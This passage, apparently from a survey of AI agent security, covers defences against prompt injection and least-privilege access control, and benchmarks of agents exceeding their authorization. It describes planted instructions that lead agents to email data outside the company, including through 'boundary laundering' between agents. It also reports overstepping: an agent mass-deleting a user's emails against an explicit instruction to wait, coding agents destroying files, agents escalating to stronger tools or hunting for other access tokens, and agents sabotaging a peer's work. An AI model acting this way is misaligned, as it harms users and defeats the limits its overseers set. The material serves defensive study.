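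readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read an order, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a complaint, only Ben and Carla may receive a message that draws on both. FIDES checks this before sending anything. It can also require that untrusted text did not influence the decision to take a consequential action.

Costa and colleagues show how this works when a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, put it in the calendar:

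1. The planner calls the tool that reads the emails. FIDES stores the untrusted text in variables and shows the planner only their names.
2. The planner asks an isolated model without tools whether the emails contain a meeting request, and allows only yes or no as an answer.
3. The planner reads the answer.
4. If it is yes, the planner has the isolated model extract the details in a fixed format, which FIDES stores in another variable.
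5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

An attacker can still cause a wrong yes or invent a meeting, but a single yes or no is too short to contain an instruction such as "forward the inbox". The company has to accept this much outside influence over the calendar, which it would probably not accept for refunds.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the restriction to short answers, which most of the tasks didn't need. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, and none with the checks on. But they marked as untrusted every type of data field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing where the attacks will come from.

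The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The middle column shows an ordinary agent with the same kind of policy checks, but without FIDES's method of hiding data.

| Environment | Ordinary agent (%) | Ordinary agent with checks (%) | FIDES with checks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
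| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

FIDES's completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's under the same checks, but 34 points lower than that of an agent with no protection. Part of this gap arose because GPT-4o handled variables poorly and sometimes confused them. With OpenAI's stronger o1 model, FIDES's score on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, and its average lead over the checked ordinary agent doubled to 16 points.

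The remaining loss of usefulness will be harder to remove. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks them because the file is untrusted. In about a fifth of all AgentDojo tasks, the right actions depend on what the data contains. A label marking a bill as external doesn't establish whether the user owes the money.

When data is hidden from an agent, it can also pass a test by guessing. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The subject line that would have shown whether a transaction was suspicious was hidden, so the agent picked a large transaction and changed the password. AgentDojo counted this as a success.

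*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that CaMeL's tracking can miss information revealed by a step that didn't run. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to no and changes it to yes only if an email contains a threat. If the value stays at no, CaMeL may still label it trusted, even though it reveals something about the email. McKerchar found in 2026 that no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL or the two-model pattern, so most companies that want this protection would have to build it themselves.

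### Permissions that combine across agents

Splitting the dangerous properties among several agents to satisfy the Rule of Two still leaves a risk, because the agents have to pass information to one another and an attacker's text can travel with it. For example, if one agent reads the complaints, a second queries the database and a third sends email, text that an attacker put in a complaint could reach the other two.

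Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. A user asked the coordinating agent to send a colleague, Julie, a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The coordinator got the data from a database agent. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address, but this did not affect either agent's plan. The coordinator then put the summary into its instruction to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the full text, including the planted instruction, as its user's request, so it also emailed the data to the outside address.

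Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term "boundary laundering" for what happens when text that one agent treats as untrusted is passed to another agent, which trusts it. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. Instructions may not contain anything that came from a tool. All tool data goes into sealed variables that the receiving agent's planner can't read.

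In tests on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, each of five models faced 949 attack attempts. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own copy of CaMeL, and never with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the extra protection lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

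The averages combine very different results for different models. Without any version of CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero for GPT-5.5 may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark. The same caution applies to the 0.2%, because every attack that still succeeded when each agent had its own copy used boundary laundering. An attacker who knew of this gap could target it and would probably succeed more often.

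Agents can also combine their permissions without messaging each other. Suppose the mail-order company has one agent that writes case notes from complaints and another that reads the notes and approves refunds. The first can't approve anything and the second never sees a customer's email, so someone reviewing each agent's permissions separately would find nothing wrong. But anyone who can influence the notes, such as a customer writing a complaint, can influence which refunds are approved.

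Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to search for such pairs before anything goes wrong. The method arranges a company's resources in a tree of divisions and teams, and measures how far apart any two of them are:

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F rises from 1 to 2 with the resources' sensitivity. Two highly sensitive resources in the same team at depth 3 might have a distance of 1.75/128, or about 0.014. If the smallest unit containing both is a division at depth 1, the distance is 1.75/8, or about 0.219.

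In this model, one agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads or if the two can exchange messages. The company sets a minimum distance and discards shorter links. It then looks for links between an agent that can approve access to something and an agent that can use that access. Separately, it checks for links that connect parts of the business it wants to keep apart.

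In Parisel's invented example, one agent requests a restricted file and writes the evidence for the request, and a second agent reads that evidence and decides whether to release the file. Each agent would pass a least-privilege check on its own, and neither agent's permissions span more than 0.219, well below the individual limit of 0.5. The pair fails because the agent making the request can shape the evidence used to decide it.

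Parisel presents no experiment, so we don't know how many real problems the method would find or how many false alarms it would raise. The method also depends on the company making good choices. In the example, the threshold equals the distance between the two agents' resources (0.21875), and a threshold of 0.22 would have removed both the link and the warning. The distance also doesn't reflect what an agent does to a resource. Reading a customer record and deleting it are zero apart, although the deletion may be much harder to reverse.

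## Cutting access down to what the task needs

Many dangerous combinations arise because an agent holds permissions it isn't using. The office assistant doesn't need to send email while it reads complaints. If the tool for sending email were removed during that step, the assistant couldn't follow a planted instruction to forward the inbox. Least privilege means limiting access in this way, but an agent's access can be too wide in several ways at once, and fixing one doesn't fix the others.

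### Five levels of narrowing

Surapani and colleagues define least privilege for agents at five levels. One is the tool inventory, the list of tools the agent can see. For a refund, the mail-order company can leave out web search and record deletion. Hiding or limiting a tool only helps if no other tool can do the same thing. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) describes thirteen experiments on three programming agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Access checks sat inside individual tools, so when the file tool blocked a write, the agent could still make it by typing a command in the shell.

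Invocation-level limits give the agent a tool only when the current step needs it. The assistant doesn't need the refund tool until it has looked up the order and seen that the parcel is missing. Argument-level limits restrict what the agent can ask a tool to do, such as which order it can refund, how much and to whom. Much of a refund's risk comes from these arguments, because a tool that accepts any order and any amount can empty the company's account.

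The data level limits how much of a tool's output reaches the model. A lookup of order 4471 might return the customer's address and ten years of purchases, and the harness can remove everything the refund doesn't require. The last level, delegation, covers which permissions a sub-agent (a helper the main agent starts for part of the work) inherits. *Ring-0 by Default* found in its experiments that sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out that a single policy for a whole task can't give two agents different authority, and proposes a harness that gives each sub-agent its own, narrower permissions.

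Suppose the employee types, "Refund order 4471, the parcel never arrived." A policy that covers all five levels can be short:

- Tools: the assistant sees the order lookup, the refund tool and outgoing email. It doesn't see the inbox, web search or deletion.
- Steps: the refund tool appears once the lookup shows no proof of delivery and no earlier refund. Email appears once the refund has gone through.
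- Arguments: one refund, for order 4471, of at most 60 euros, to the original payment method. One email, to the address on the order.
- Data: the lookup returns the amount paid, the delivery and refund status and the email address, but no text that the customer wrote.
- Sub-agents: none.
- Anything else: the harness refuses and tells the employee. All these permissions end when the email has gone out.

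Under this policy the assistant never reads a stranger's words, so a customer's email can't hijack it, and the worst it is likely to do by mistake is lose 60 euros and send an odd email. But the policy was easy to write because the employee supplied the order number. A request like "Refund everyone who wrote this morning to say their parcel never arrived" doesn't include order numbers, so the assistant has to read strangers' emails to find the orders before anyone can write the argument rules.

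### Progent: rules on each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) has a language model write the policy and ordinary software enforce it. The model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes rules that each allow or forbid one tool depending on its arguments, such as "allow a refund if the order is 4471 and the amount is at most 60". Before every tool call, a fixed procedure checks the rules that forbid, then the rules that allow, and blocks any call that no rule covers. When a call is blocked, the agent gets an error message with the reason, so it can try something else.

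The model can propose a new policy as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then compares the two versions. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and Progent applies it at once. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. For the missing parcels, the initial policy might allow only reading this morning's mail. After the assistant has read it, the model proposes refunds of up to 60 euros for orders 4471, 4480 and 4502, which is an expansion, so the employee sees the list. When a lookup shows that order 4480 cost only 35 euros, the model lowers that limit, and this takes effect automatically. If a planted instruction fools the model into allowing email to a criminal's address, that is an expansion too, and Progent can't apply it silently.

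Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and on ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. An older defence let a model pick the tools for a task but ignored their arguments. It stopped fewer attacks and the agent completed fewer tasks, because the defence either removed a tool the task needed or left that tool fully open.

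These results assume a careless user who approves every expansion. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. Most of the protection comes from the initial policy, which cut attack success to 2.5% on its own, with no updates. The model writes that policy before the agent has read anything an attacker could have altered. Many AgentDojo requests are also explicit about what the task needs, which requests to an office assistant often won't be.

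Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, which suggests that approvals would be rare. But in the AgentDojo tests, Progent started out allowing read-only tools that Shi and colleagues considered non-sensitive, so the agent seldom had to ask before reading. A company with 50,000 customer records would want to restrict reading too, and would probably see more approval requests.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile text in a tool's output may cause an update to loosen those policies. The solver's check addresses the second problem only if whoever approves expansions sometimes refuses them. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the policy. For example, a fraudster who writes a convincing complaint about a parcel that did arrive will get onto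 the list of refunds.

### MiniScope and PAuth: the smallest grant

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent's permissions without trusting a language model to choose them. The agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. MiniScope looks up which OAuth scopes would permit each call, works out the smallest set that covers the plan, and asks the user to grant any that are missing. The user can refuse or grant permission once, for the session, or always. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials and attaches them only to calls that the granted scopes permit.

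A scope's cost is the number of methods (individual operations) it unlocks. If x(s) is 1 when MiniScope picks scope s and 0 when it doesn't, the problem is to

minimise Σ cost(s) × x(s), with at least one chosen scope permitting each planned call.

Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can give an agent more access than its plan needs. Suppose a plan has two calls. The narrowest scope for the first unlocks 5 methods and the narrowest for the second unlocks 6, for a total of 11, but a third scope permits both calls and unlocks only 8. Scopes often overlap like this in practice. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be authorized in more than one way.

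In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to reply to the latest email, which contains a request to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope then prompts the user for full access to Gmail, including deletion. The user can refuse, but sending the reply would have required a new permission anyway, so the user has to notice that this prompt also mentions deletion.

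Zhu and colleagues measured how small the grants were rather than how many attacks succeeded. They wrote synthetic requests for ten real applications and had language models choose scopes for the same plans. Commercial models chose the smallest sufficient grant 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. For tasks that spanned several applications, GPT-5, the best model, chose scopes that allowed 12% more methods than necessary on average, while Qwen 3, an open model, chose scopes that allowed more than twice as many.

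Companies also grant more access than is needed. Zhu and colleagues checked the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when it needed only 32. Those scopes allowed it to change and delete email, although it was advertised as only reading email.

MiniScope can't narrow access further than the scopes themselves. Once the employee has allowed the assistant to send email, MiniScope doesn't limit whom it can write to. Zhu and colleagues accept this because finer permissions would mean more prompts. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, aims for finer permissions without the extra prompts. OAuth grants access to an operator, such as "transfer money", while PAuth treats the user's request itself as authorization for only the particular operations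 it implies, such as transferring $100 to Bob.

This is ideal for a request like "refund order 4471", but with "refund everyone who wrote this morning", someone still has to decide whether to include an email sent at 12.05, or one from a customer who only asked where the parcel was. Surapani and colleagues warn that such requests are ambiguous and that a manipulated one could give the agent more access than the user intended.

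### Showing a risky tool only at the step that needs it

AgenTRIM narrows an agent's access at each step. According to Surapani and colleagues, it reconstructs and verifies the interfaces of the agent's tools before the agent goes into use. While the agent works, AgenTRIM filters the tools to fit the current state of the task and validates the agent's calls to them. Surapani and colleagues give no success rates for AgenTRIM or PAuth.

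Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, do report results for a similar idea, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG). Each tool has a contract that lists what it needs, what it produces, how risky it is and which facts must authorize it. Sending an email, for instance, is high-risk and requires a confirmed recipient. RACG takes these contracts, the goal and the current state, and looks for the route to the goal with the lowest score:

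score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. With λ at its default of 2, a high-risk tool counts as much as eight extra steps, so RACG chooses a safe route even if it is up to seven steps longer. It then shows the agent only the next tool on the route. If that tool is risky and not yet authorized, RACG shows a step that could authorize it, such as a confirmation. If no such step exists, it withholds the risky tool and asks the user to intervene.

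Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 synthetic tasks with a library of 100 tools. For 80 of the tasks, they also planted instructions in three phrasings. A simple program took the agent's place and followed every planted instruction whose target tool was visible to it, which made the test harsher than it would be with any real model.

| Tools the agent can see | Injection success (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
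|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 100 |
| The ten that best match the request's keywords | 100 | 100 |
| Those that could run in the current state | 75 | 100 |
| The next on the shortest route, ignoring risk | 25 | 100 |
| RACG with λ = 0.5 | 0 | 89 |
| RACG with λ = 2 | 0 | 100 |

When seven real models replaced the program, injections succeeded in 25% of attacked tasks for every model if the method ignored risk, and in none under RACG. The 25% is the share of attacked tasks that Iyer and Babu had built with a dangerous shortcut. Their harness also forced the models to choose one of the visible tools where possible, so the identical scores are probably weak evidence about the models' own judgement.

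RACG's protection depends on where the authorizing facts come from. When planted text could forge them, injection success rose back to 25%. Some of the benchmark's own facts are also weak. For example, reading an email establishes approval to delete it. RACG also doesn't check tool arguments. In a task to answer a colleague's email, the sending tool appears only after the agent has read the message, but a planted instruction could still change the address. A Progent rule that fixes the recipient would prevent this, so the two methods would work better together than alone. Neither tracks where a value came from, as information-flow defences do.

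### Knowing in advance what a task needs

Before the agent acts, each of these systems needs a statement of what the task requires, whether it comes from a model, the agent's plan or a tool's contract. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can produce one. Its benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic tasks for agents that work in a terminal. The model reads the instruction, looks at the environment and writes a policy listing the files the agent may read, write or execute. Human reviewers had checked the correct permissions. Test programs then determined whether the task could still be completed under the policy and whether an attack could still succeed.

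A good policy has to be sufficient (it includes everything the task needs) and tight (it includes nothing else). Leading models often wrote policies that were neither, leaving out a permission that some step required while granting access to files that were sensitive or that the task never used. For example, a model might omit permission for a test suite to write temporary files but allow the agent to read a file of passwords. Telling the model to be stricter or more generous would make one of these errors worse.

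More reasoning didn't solve the problem. It made each model more consistent in its own kind of error, with some writing broad policies that left them open to attack and others writing tight policies that were likely to block the task. Yan and colleagues think the models erred because they were doing two jobs at once, so they split the work into two steps. The models first simulated the task step by step and listed everything it might touch, then questioned each entry. For models that had been too tight, this raised success on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8%, and it reduced attack success for every model tested. A person writing a policy by hand could work in the same order.

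Excess access is also common in the skills that developers publish, which are packages of instructions and scripts that add an ability to an agent. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills and confirmed that 6,590, or nearly 10%, could take actions beyond the user's task. Constraining those skills cut such actions by 88.56% without stopping legitimate work, so much of the excess was unnecessary. Another approach is to train models to prefer lower privileges, as in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026).

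A task may have no single smallest grant of access, even when someone knows exactly what the task involves. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. For 3.2% of the Google tasks and about 30–33% of those on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's office services, there were two or more minimal grants, each allowing operations that the others didn't. Microsoft's privilege scale doesn't always help to choose between grants, because it assigns the same level to one that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses a program can call) and one that reaches 11.

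MiniScope would settle such a tie by counting methods, which is better than nothing but treats reading a calendar and deleting one as equally serious. A company would do better to compare the possible losses, even roughly, because ten methods that read an order's status are safer than one that deletes the order.

### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

Least privilege also depends on whose account the agent uses. If the office assistant runs under the employee's account, it can do whatever the employee can, and the logs don't show which of them took an action. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a stated purpose and a named person responsible for it. Its roles should match small units of work, such as "create a draft ticket", with separate roles for reading and for making changes. Each service the agent calls should check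 the agent's role itself instead of assuming an earlier step did.

Microsoft advises giving an agent a stable identity but temporary privileges. The assistant would normally hold a minimal role, gain the right to issue refunds for one job, and lose that right automatically when the job ends. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes. It also recommends a limit on each agent's role that holds even if someone changes the agent's policy, so that an agent able to edit its own permissions can't raise them above the limit.

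Short credential lifetimes help most against theft or forgotten credentials, but do little against a fast mistake. Claude Code's reported deletion of 48,218 live files took 103 seconds, and even a 15-minute credential lasts almost nine times as long. Surapani and colleagues note that a token may outlive its task or expire halfway through, so it is better to end access when the task ends than after a fixed time, provided that the harness can tell when the task has ended.

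Permissions also tend to grow. Microsoft describes a pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad read role because that is quick. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants wider access than intended without redesigning the role. AWS warns against a similar habit of adding permissions whenever the agent hits an access error, without asking whether the agent should have been trying to access that resource. AWS offers a tool that drafts a policy from logs of the access an agent has used. This is a good way to find unneeded permissions, but the logs also include access the agent should not have used, and they don't show what a new kind of task will require.

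### When tight grants break the work

The main objection to limiting access this way is that open-ended work can't be specified in advance. An engineer who asks an agent to find out why a service is slow doesn't know which logs matter, and if the agent can't see the right one, it may confidently blame something else. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an account of a year of internal deployments in which overly narrow permissions left agents working from incomplete information, while broad permissions let small mistakes do large damage. The paper therefore recommends setting read and write access separately. The engineer's agent could have broad read access, except to sensitive data, and no write access.

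Agents also handle refusals badly. *Permission Denied* (2026) presents Boundary-Bench, which adds limits on network access, files and system privileges to existing programming tests. The operating system enforces the limits, and nobody tells the agent about them. When a limit blocked them, agents tended to run out of time or submit a wrong solution instead of stopping early. The researchers also checked which tasks could still be solved under the strictest limits, to separate the agents' own failures from tasks the limits had made impossible. Some of the agents' failures may have happened because they weren't told about the limits. Progent tells the agent why it blocked a call, which should at least make it easier for the agent to change course or ask for help.

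The usual reply is that the agent can start with little access and request more. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes PORTICO, a system that does this for coding agents. A contract for the task lists the access the agent starts with and the further access it may request. In the paper's example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file to another. It starts with access to the first file and its test. When it reaches the boundary between the two files, it requests the second, and PORTICO grants access for that step and withdraws it afterwards. PORTICO refuses a request for a plausible-looking file of packaging notes because the contract doesn't mention it.

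The same approach would help with customers who forget their order numbers. The contract could let the assistant look up one order per complaint by the sender's address, and only while it is handling that complaint. The assistant could then finish the task without standing access to the whole database.

Whatever an agent has read stays in the conversation after its access is withdrawn, so an assistant that loses access to the database and then gains outgoing email can still send what it saw. PORTICO's contract also has to cover the request in advance. When a request is unexpected, someone has to judge whether the agent has discovered a need or has read a planted instruction, and Shi and colleagues point out that both arrive through the same channel. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that more consequential changes in authority should meet more friction. Permission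 to read one more log could then be nearly automatic, while a person would have to approve restarting the service.

This answers most of the objection, but it works best when a task needs a few extra permissions of a predictable kind. An agent investigating an unfamiliar fault may need dozens, and each request interrupts either the agent or a person.

### Costs that the evaluations leave out

Surapani and colleagues complain that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege. They want researchers to report false denials (harmless actions that the system blocks), delays and the burden on users, alongside how often attacks succeed. The evaluations of Progent, MiniScope and RACG each cover only some of these measures, so the systems may have more drawbacks than the results show.

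MiniScope added only 1–6% to the time a task took, for example from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds for tasks across several applications. But Zhu and colleagues didn't count the time users spend answering prompts, and five seconds spent reading a single prompt would roughly double the length of such a task.

They simulated three months of requests to Gmail to estimate how often users would see a prompt. Between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. An employee who makes 100 requests a day would therefore face 18 to 60 prompts. At ten seconds each, that is three to ten minutes, or $1.50 to $5 a day at $30 an hour. The company can afford this if the assistant's emails bring in $30 a day, as in the earlier example. This calculation assumes that the employee reads the sixtieth prompt as carefully as the first, which a simulation can't establish.

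False denials are easy to miss because most benchmarks count only completed tasks. If a policy blocks a harmless call and the agent finds a slower way to finish, the task still counts as a success. Iyer and Babu measured cases where a withheld tool made a task fail, and the result depended heavily on the setting λ. At λ = 2, RACG blocked none of the tasks that needed a risky tool, but at λ = 0.5 it blocked half of them.

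Small error rates also add up over a long task. If a policy wrongly blocks one call in 100, a task with 20 calls has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block. In an office, each wrongful block gives someone a reason to broaden the agent's access.

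## Whether agents stay within what they were authorized to do

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence effort (Fortune, 2026), asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails without asking. While Yue asked what was going on, it ran a command it had labelled the "nuclear option", to trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Willison (2026) reproduces her post about the incident and describes a screenshot of the chat.

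*Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) attributes the deletions to context compaction, in which an agent's software shortens a conversation that has become too long for the model. The main inbox held far more text than the test inbox, and the instruction to wait was lost when the software shortened the conversation. These accounts rest on Yue's own posts, but the explanation seems likely because it fits the facts. OpenClaw had permission to delete email throughout, and the instruction to wait was the only restraint on its use of that permission.

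Read-only access would have prevented the loss. But a company can rarely limit an agent's permissions to exactly what a user has asked for. When the agent is able to do more than that, the outcome depends on how it behaves. Several experiments in 2026 measured this behavior.

### How often agents overstep

AuthorizationBench, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues released in October 2026, starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. For each case, they wrote down the user's instruction, what counts as finishing the task, and the specific actions the user had not authorized. They then made 242 more tasks by varying the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure, for a total of 286. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's private code in a reply.

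In the test environment, the agent can take the unauthorized action but can always finish the task without it. Each task also includes something that could lead the agent to overstep, such as a vague request, a tempting item next to the one the user asked about, or a proper procedure that takes more steps than a shortcut. A simulated user answers the agent's questions but doesn't otherwise intervene.

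Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents acted outside their authorization in 19.2% of runs. Rates ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

Whether agents completed a task was unrelated to whether they stayed in scope. They overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed and in about a fifth of those they didn't, and completion and overstepping rates were uncorrelated across the 24 configurations. A company that judges an agent only by whether it finishes the job would therefore miss the overstepping. GLM 5.3 completed about 95% of its tasks, but its configurations had the three highest rates of completing a task while overstepping.

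| Comparison | Out of authorization (%) | |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Low: 19.3 | High: 19.1 |
| Direct harm from the unauthorized action | Yes: 17.9 | No: 20.8 |
| Source of the pressure | Malicious injection: 17.6 | Ordinary circumstances: 23.5 |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing | Yes: 14.0 | No: 21.6 |

More reasoning changed the rate by between -5.9 and +5.6 percentage points, depending on the model and harness, and none of these changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The difference between harmful and harmless oversteps could also be due to chance. The evidence for a difference between ordinary and malicious pressure is stronger (p = 0.002, from 87 matched pairs of tasks). One plausible reason for this difference is that developers train models to resist planted instructions, but a colleague's remark that something is surely fine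 doesn't look like an attack.

The study design doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. They built the tasks from cases where an agent had already gone wrong and put pressure into every one, including malicious pressure in 118 of the 286. Many ordinary tasks involve no such pressure. The benchmark could also miss oversteps, because it counts only actions listed in advance and stops each run after about five minutes. The 19.2% is useful for comparing agents under the same conditions, but the mail-order company can't treat it as its office assistant's error rate.

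The link between consulting the user and staying within authorization remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and domain, but they did not assign some agents to ask and others not to. Agents may ask more often on tasks where the boundary is easy to see, and those tasks would be easier to get right anyway. The simulated user also refused every unauthorized proposal, whereas a busy employee might approve one by mistake. Asking probably does help, since an agent that is refused has a clear reason to stop, but measuring the effect would take an experiment that randomly requires or forbids questions.

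### The wording of the request and the harness

Programming agents can be tested more specifically, because software can check exactly which files they touched. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 7,500 trials of 500 harmless tasks, using four products and six models with the products' permission checks turned off. In one example, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two project files, two pieces of trash and an old file with the only copy of some passwords still in use. A careful agent would delete the trash and ask about the rest, but three of the four products destroyed the passwords.

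Each scenario contains traps like the password file, and a run counts as overeager if the agent sets off at least one. To make sure each scenario could distinguish careful agents from careless ones, Qu and colleagues first tested it with scripted cautious, moderate and aggressive behaviour. They included it only if the cautious script set off fewer traps than the aggressive one.

They also wrote two versions of 76 scenarios, identical except that one stated what the user had authorized. In Claude Code, removing that statement raised the overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents mostly obeyed stated limits but overstepped much more often when they had to infer them.

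The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. Qu and colleagues picked these scenarios by hand, and when they varied four other features as well, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. Without the block, the rate for MiniMax-M2.7 was 21.1% in one set of runs and 6.6% in another.

On the main set of 500 scenarios, the choice of harness mattered more than the choice of model:

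| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 (%) | MiniMax-M2.7 (%) | GLM-4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7 | 11.8 | 12.8 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4 | 10.0 | 13.1 |
| Codex CLI | 5.4 | 6.6 | 13.5 |
| OpenHands | 1.1 | 0.2 | 4.5 |

Qu and colleagues attribute the low rates in OpenHands to its tendency to ask whether to continue. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than Claude Code (74.8% against 69.9%), but they excluded the OpenHands runs that timed out, which may make it look better than it is. The absolute rates are probably a little too high, because when a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the software had flagged were acceptable. These were all in one type of scenario.

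AuthorizationBench found almost no difference between the three harnesses it tested, with averages from 18.1% to 19.7%, even though one of them was OpenHands. This may be because Zhang and colleagues gave every harness the same task tools and the same way to ask the user, whereas Qu and colleagues ran the products closer to their default setup. If so, a built-in pause protects the user, and other products could copy it.

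*SNARE* (2026), a follow-up that adapts its scenarios to draw out overeager behaviour, found it in 19.51% of harmless tasks. This is close to AuthorizationBench's 19.2%, but probably by coincidence, since both figures depend on how strongly the test scenarios encourage agents to overstep.

### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

An agent can use a more powerful tool than it needs without breaking any instruction. If a user asks what is on today's calendar, a tool that reads only the calendar is enough, but a tool that also searches the user's email and files would find the answer too. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench to measure how often agents choose the more powerful tool when the less powerful one is enough.

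Each of its 544 scenarios offers three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which can do the job alone. The low-privilege tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns, and it fails if it uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege ones.

Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models chose high-privilege tools much more often after errors. GPT-5.2 picked one straight away in only 5 scenarios, but it did so in 13 after one low-privilege tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. This resembles the case in Anthropic's incident log where an agent hit a login error and began looking for other access tokens. A company that tests an agent only while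 every service is working would see little of this behaviour.

Ordinary safety training didn't stop agents from using needlessly strong tools. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. One model's harm score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of needlessly strong tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other's harm score fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, while its use of needlessly strong tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Learning which requests to refuse is little help when the request is harmless and only the method is excessive.

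### Acting on another agent's work

Companies often set an agent's permissions by role but assign its work by task, so an agent may be able to change things that belong to a colleague. Kanchi (2026) argues in *Permitted but Unauthorized* that no organisation can redraw its permissions for every task. This may be too pessimistic, since systems such as Progent write a policy for each request, but many companies today don't adjust permissions for each task.

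Kanchi's main experiment placed two copies of the same model in a simulated software release system. Written assignments gave each agent one release, but both agents could cancel or restart either. They shared a limited number of machines and had a deadline, and one started behind. Kanchi varied three things: whether an agent's reward depended on beating the other, whether the list of possible actions shown to it included interfering with the other's release, and whether that list stated what the agent would gain. The tool for interfering was available in every condition.

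Each combination had 52 runs per model. The table gives the number in which an agent interfered with the other's release.

| Reward | Interference on the list? | Gain stated? | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
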